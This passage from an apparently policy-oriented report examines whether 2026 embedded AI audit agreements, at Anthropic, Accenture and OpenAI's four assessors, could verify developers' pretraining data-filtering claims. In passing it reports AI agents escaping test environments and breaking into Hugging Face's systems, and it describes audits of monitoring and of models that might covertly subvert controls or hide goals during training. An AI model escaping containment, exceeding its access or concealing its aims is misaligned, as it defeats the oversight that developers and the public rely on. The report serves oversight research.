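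These rules closely match a design fixed in advance, full reporting and open records. They let regulators rely on company-run trials without repeating each one, which would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Checking is easier for AI in one respect, because an auditor can replay a segment of training from a saved checkpoint, whereas a regulator can't rerun a patient's treatment.

AI developers have less reason than drug companies to run experiments on an outsider's terms. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the regulator accepts the evidence, but an AI developer can release a model without showing anyone a matched pair of models, and it can refuse an experiment whose results might embarrass it. Outsiders with their own computing power could at least run a smaller version of an experiment that a developer had refused.

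## Do the audits agreed in 2026 cover pretraining?

Outsiders may be able to audit what a developer has already done even if it refuses to run their experiments. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. None of the audit scopes published so far includes a claim about pretraining data.

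### What evaluators had seen by the summer

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments relied on public information and products that anyone could use. Developers who gave assessors more access did so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. The developers could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessors published.

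In June the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had provided for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had interface access to the final model and a version without guardrails, and could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. METR listed no training data. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. With this access, METR could test claims about the model's capabilities but couldn't verify whether OpenAI had filtered the training corpus.

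A few evaluators had worked on site by then or soon did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes two such visits. In March, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a third project, from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring.

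None of these projects concerned pretraining, but they show how much an evaluator's terms matter. In the third, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything OpenAI redacted.

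The Hugging Face investigation shows the advantage of being able to make follow-up requests. METR and Redwood asked how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved inadequate. The visit grew from two planned days to six, though the evaluators still could not query the model involved. An auditor checking a filter would also need to make follow-up requests, because the first sample of documents nearly always raises questions about where the rest came from.

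According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI-assisted analysis of the transcripts and messages cost about $400,000 in API credits, roughly the price of training five matched pairs of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Experiments of that size would therefore not be out of proportion to what an audit already costs.

### Training-run assessments

In July, Apollo Research proposed training-run assessments, which would let outsiders examine the training process, but Apollo defines them as an analysis of post-training. A model that secretly pursues its own goals might show signs of this halfway through post-training and conceal them by the end, so a test of the finished model could miss them.

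Apollo describes three kinds of assessment. In the first, evaluators test intermediate checkpoints, either by sending the developer a fixed set of tests to run or by querying the checkpoints themselves. Apollo considers direct querying strictly more useful because evaluators can follow up on what they find. In the second, a data inspection, evaluators examine the example conversations, the reinforcement learning tasks and reward models, and records of the model's attempts at those tasks. In the third, a process review, the developer documents each decision it made during the run, including what it noticed and how it responded.

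All three kinds of audit would work for pretraining with small changes. Tests of pretraining checkpoints could show when a model begins to acquire dangerous knowledge, and auditors could inspect the corpus much as they would post-training data. The process review might add the most, because it would cover the decisions that published accounts of filtering leave out. With a log of every filter a developer tried, including the date, model size and result, auditors could answer several of the questions that Anthropic's critics asked after Jerry Wei's statement.

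Apollo's reason for wanting process reviews also applies to filters. A developer who sees a problem during training may fix the cause, or add data that makes the symptom disappear. Each response can be reasonable, but after enough of them the developer has in effect trained the model to pass the developer's own checks. Choosing filters by their test scores carries the same risk, and the log would record how many filters the team had tried.

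Apollo expects process reviews to expose less intellectual property than data inspections, and suggests ways to make inspections easier for developers to accept. A developer could share only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently, or open up an old training run whose secrets are now less valuable. Both ideas suit pretraining. If the developer shuffled the corpus, the text used between two checkpoints is close to a random sample of what passed the filter, which an auditor needs to estimate how much the filter missed. Inspecting an old run could also settle open questions, such as whether Anthropic filtered weapons-related text from the data for Claude Opus 4.

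Developers have little commercial reason to arrange any of this. Apollo doubts it can sell the assessments as help with debugging, because developers already have the skill and motive to fix faults that hurt their products. Outsiders are most useful on questions that developers have less reason to pursue, such as whether a company abandoned filtering too early, since a wrong answer there would not make the product worse.

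### GovAI's three priorities

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to begin with three areas: the monitoring of AI agents that a company uses internally, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models themselves, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Their reasons are that agents had recently escaped their test environments at several companies, that the pilots had shown such work to be feasible, and that evaluators can hardly do it from outside a company.

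In an appendix table of other possible uses, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could assess a developer's broader training practices, including the integrity of its training data. They add that this would require closer integration with the entire team working on the model's capabilities than they recommend for alignment assessments. Tests of dangerous capabilities are in the same appendix. A company could follow the paper's minimum recommendations in full without letting anyone check a claim that it had filtered its corpus or that its model lacked the knowledge in question. However, Charnock and colleagues describe the three areas as a minimum and want evaluators to go further.

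Charnock and colleagues' general rules would help with pretraining more than their list of priorities does. Under these rules, evaluators should have the same access as the employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. Developers should also grant requests for further information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should explain to the evaluator. Applied literally to pretraining, the equal-access rule could give evaluators more than records. Employees who study filters can presumably start training runs, so an evaluator with the same access could train a matched pair of models on the company's own machines. Charnock and colleagues don't propose this, although they do want evaluators to stress-test alignment techniques with resources comparable to those of internal researchers.

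They also recommend continuous assessments. Some regulated industries already work this way. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant. A pretraining run can last months, so a three-week visit would cover only part of it. An evaluator present from the start can also fingerprint the corpus before training begins.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* quotes his call for companies to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check whether developers keep their safety commitments, report incidents and assess alignment. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei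 promised evaluators desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. Anthropic could redact confidential or security-sensitive material from their reports, but could not remove findings for being unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would offer similar access.

Six days later Anthropic named its first evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the tasks as evaluating models and trying to make them misbehave, assessing alignment, and testing safeguards. None of these tasks requires access to the pretraining corpus.

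The description of access is broader than the list of tasks. Embedded evaluators will be able to "watch models take shape in training" and follow the decisions that govern how Anthropic builds them. Models first take shape in pretraining, and those decisions include the one not to filter weapons-related text, so an evaluator could reasonably ask to see the experiments behind it. But Anthropic also wrote that many details were still being worked out and that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report. The announcement therefore leaves open whether Accenture will be able to ask about those experiments or publish what it learns.

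Anthropic and Accenture should be able to afford the set of matched pairs priced earlier at about $1.8 million. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $400 million a year between them, so the set would take less than half of one per cent of a year's spending.

The evaluators' independence is less certain. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Their minimum conditions were that no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator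 should have no other significant business with such companies, and that its payment should not depend on its findings. Direct payment by the developer does not by itself break the last condition, but it gives the evaluator a financial interest in keeping the developer as a client.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce studies and tests the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, has the fullest collection of the agreements' terms. A dash in the table means that the published accounts used here give no detail on that point.

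| Assessor | Task | Length | Material | Compute for its own tests | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions | Yes, amount not given | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence |
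| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records for that run | Within "agreed" resources | — |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests after training | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documentation | Yes, amount not given | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
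| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by examining model internals | — | — | — | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

METR and Transluce will work on later stages of training. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that METR can decide what to investigate and how to test the model, but its assignment covers only a single reinforcement learning run. Its proposed second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had no agreed scope yet. Goodfire's work on "training runs" could in principle include pretraining, though its main purpose is to help OpenAI's own staff.

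Apollo's assignment comes closest to covering pretraining. It will assess four claims, the first of which is that training did not incentivise subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on it. Pretraining could affect whether that claim is true, because Tice and colleagues found that the material about AI systems in a pretraining corpus can change how often a model chooses misaligned actions. An assessor who looked only at reinforcement learning could therefore miss one source of subversion.

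Apollo may not be able to examine pretraining, however. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access includes relevant code and datasets, the results of reinforcement learning runs, and queries to intermediate checkpoints, all limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. It could honestly give all three permitted reasons for withholding a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens.

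Suppose Apollo wanted to know whether OpenAI had ever tested a filter for stories about AI, and an employee mentioned an unpublished trial. Apollo could not publish that based on the conversation alone. It would need a formal statement from OpenAI confirming the trial, or evidence of its own, such as the training logs. If OpenAI declined to make the statement, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Readers would then know that a question had gone unanswered, which system cards usually don't disclose.

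To measure the filter's effect, Apollo would need two models that differ only in whether the filter was applied. It could train them within its four months if OpenAI lent it a large enough cluster, but it has no stated right to train models from scratch. OpenAI promised tools and compute for "independent testing", which would ordinarily mean running tests on existing models.

An embedded evaluator could quickly examine OpenAI's negative results on data filtering. The filter, the test scores and the list of runs should be in the company's records. None of the four assessors has been asked to look at them.

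### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics of the agreements compare them with Altman's promise of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved, but it must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. None of the four assessors can read Slack, the messaging system employees use to discuss their work.

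thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main purpose of the original pledge. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at the company he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public commitment.

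OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims".

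Parts of that reply are fair. Runaway agents caused the summer's incidents, so it was reasonable to assign scarce evaluators to agents first. The planned second stage with Transluce is meant to be broader than the first, which supports OpenAI's statement that access will grow. The small scopes may reflect priorities more than any wish by the company to hide something.

Of the problems critics raise, the audits' narrow scopes are the largest obstacle to auditing pretraining. Full access to Slack would not help an evaluator investigate a data filter if the contract covers only a reinforcement learning run. Restrictions on access to staff and messages would do less harm than narrow scopes but more than redactions, because abandoned trials may survive only in the memories and conversations of the people who ran them. Redactions would do limited harm. A reader doesn't need the filter's keyword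 list if an independent evaluator has seen it and can publish the share of documents removed and the two models' scores.

### What the law lets officials ask for

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said its agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. A pretraining filter is arguably a safety control, but the accord is voluntary, so nobody can use it to compel a company to show its filter.

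US state laws go further but don't deal directly with training data. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Illinois' SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with the section of the law that imposes this duty. The audits begin in 2028. What auditors can ask about pretraining will probably depend on the developer's framework. If a company commits in its framework to filtering certain subjects out of its training data, an auditor would have something to check. Without that commitment, an auditor would have much less reason to ask for the corpus, so a company might decide to leave filtering out of its framework.

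The European Union's AI Act gives officials the most direct route to training data. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it, for example by filtering. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties, including by giving incomplete or misleading answers. An official could ask Anthropic what "classification" means in its published descriptions of its training data, and the company could not simply decline to reply. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

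If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission, and perhaps the courts, will have to settle whether that extends to the code and logs of a data filter. The EU's code of practice for these models separately requires companies that sign it to have qualified outside evaluators test the models, which helps verify claims about capabilities.

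These powers could let officials settle many process claims, but the Act also obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets, so outside researchers might never see the answers. For effect claims, the Commission is in much the same position as a private auditor. It can demand the scores of an unfiltered twin if the developer trained one, but the Act's provisions on documentation and evaluation do not mention requiring a developer to train one.
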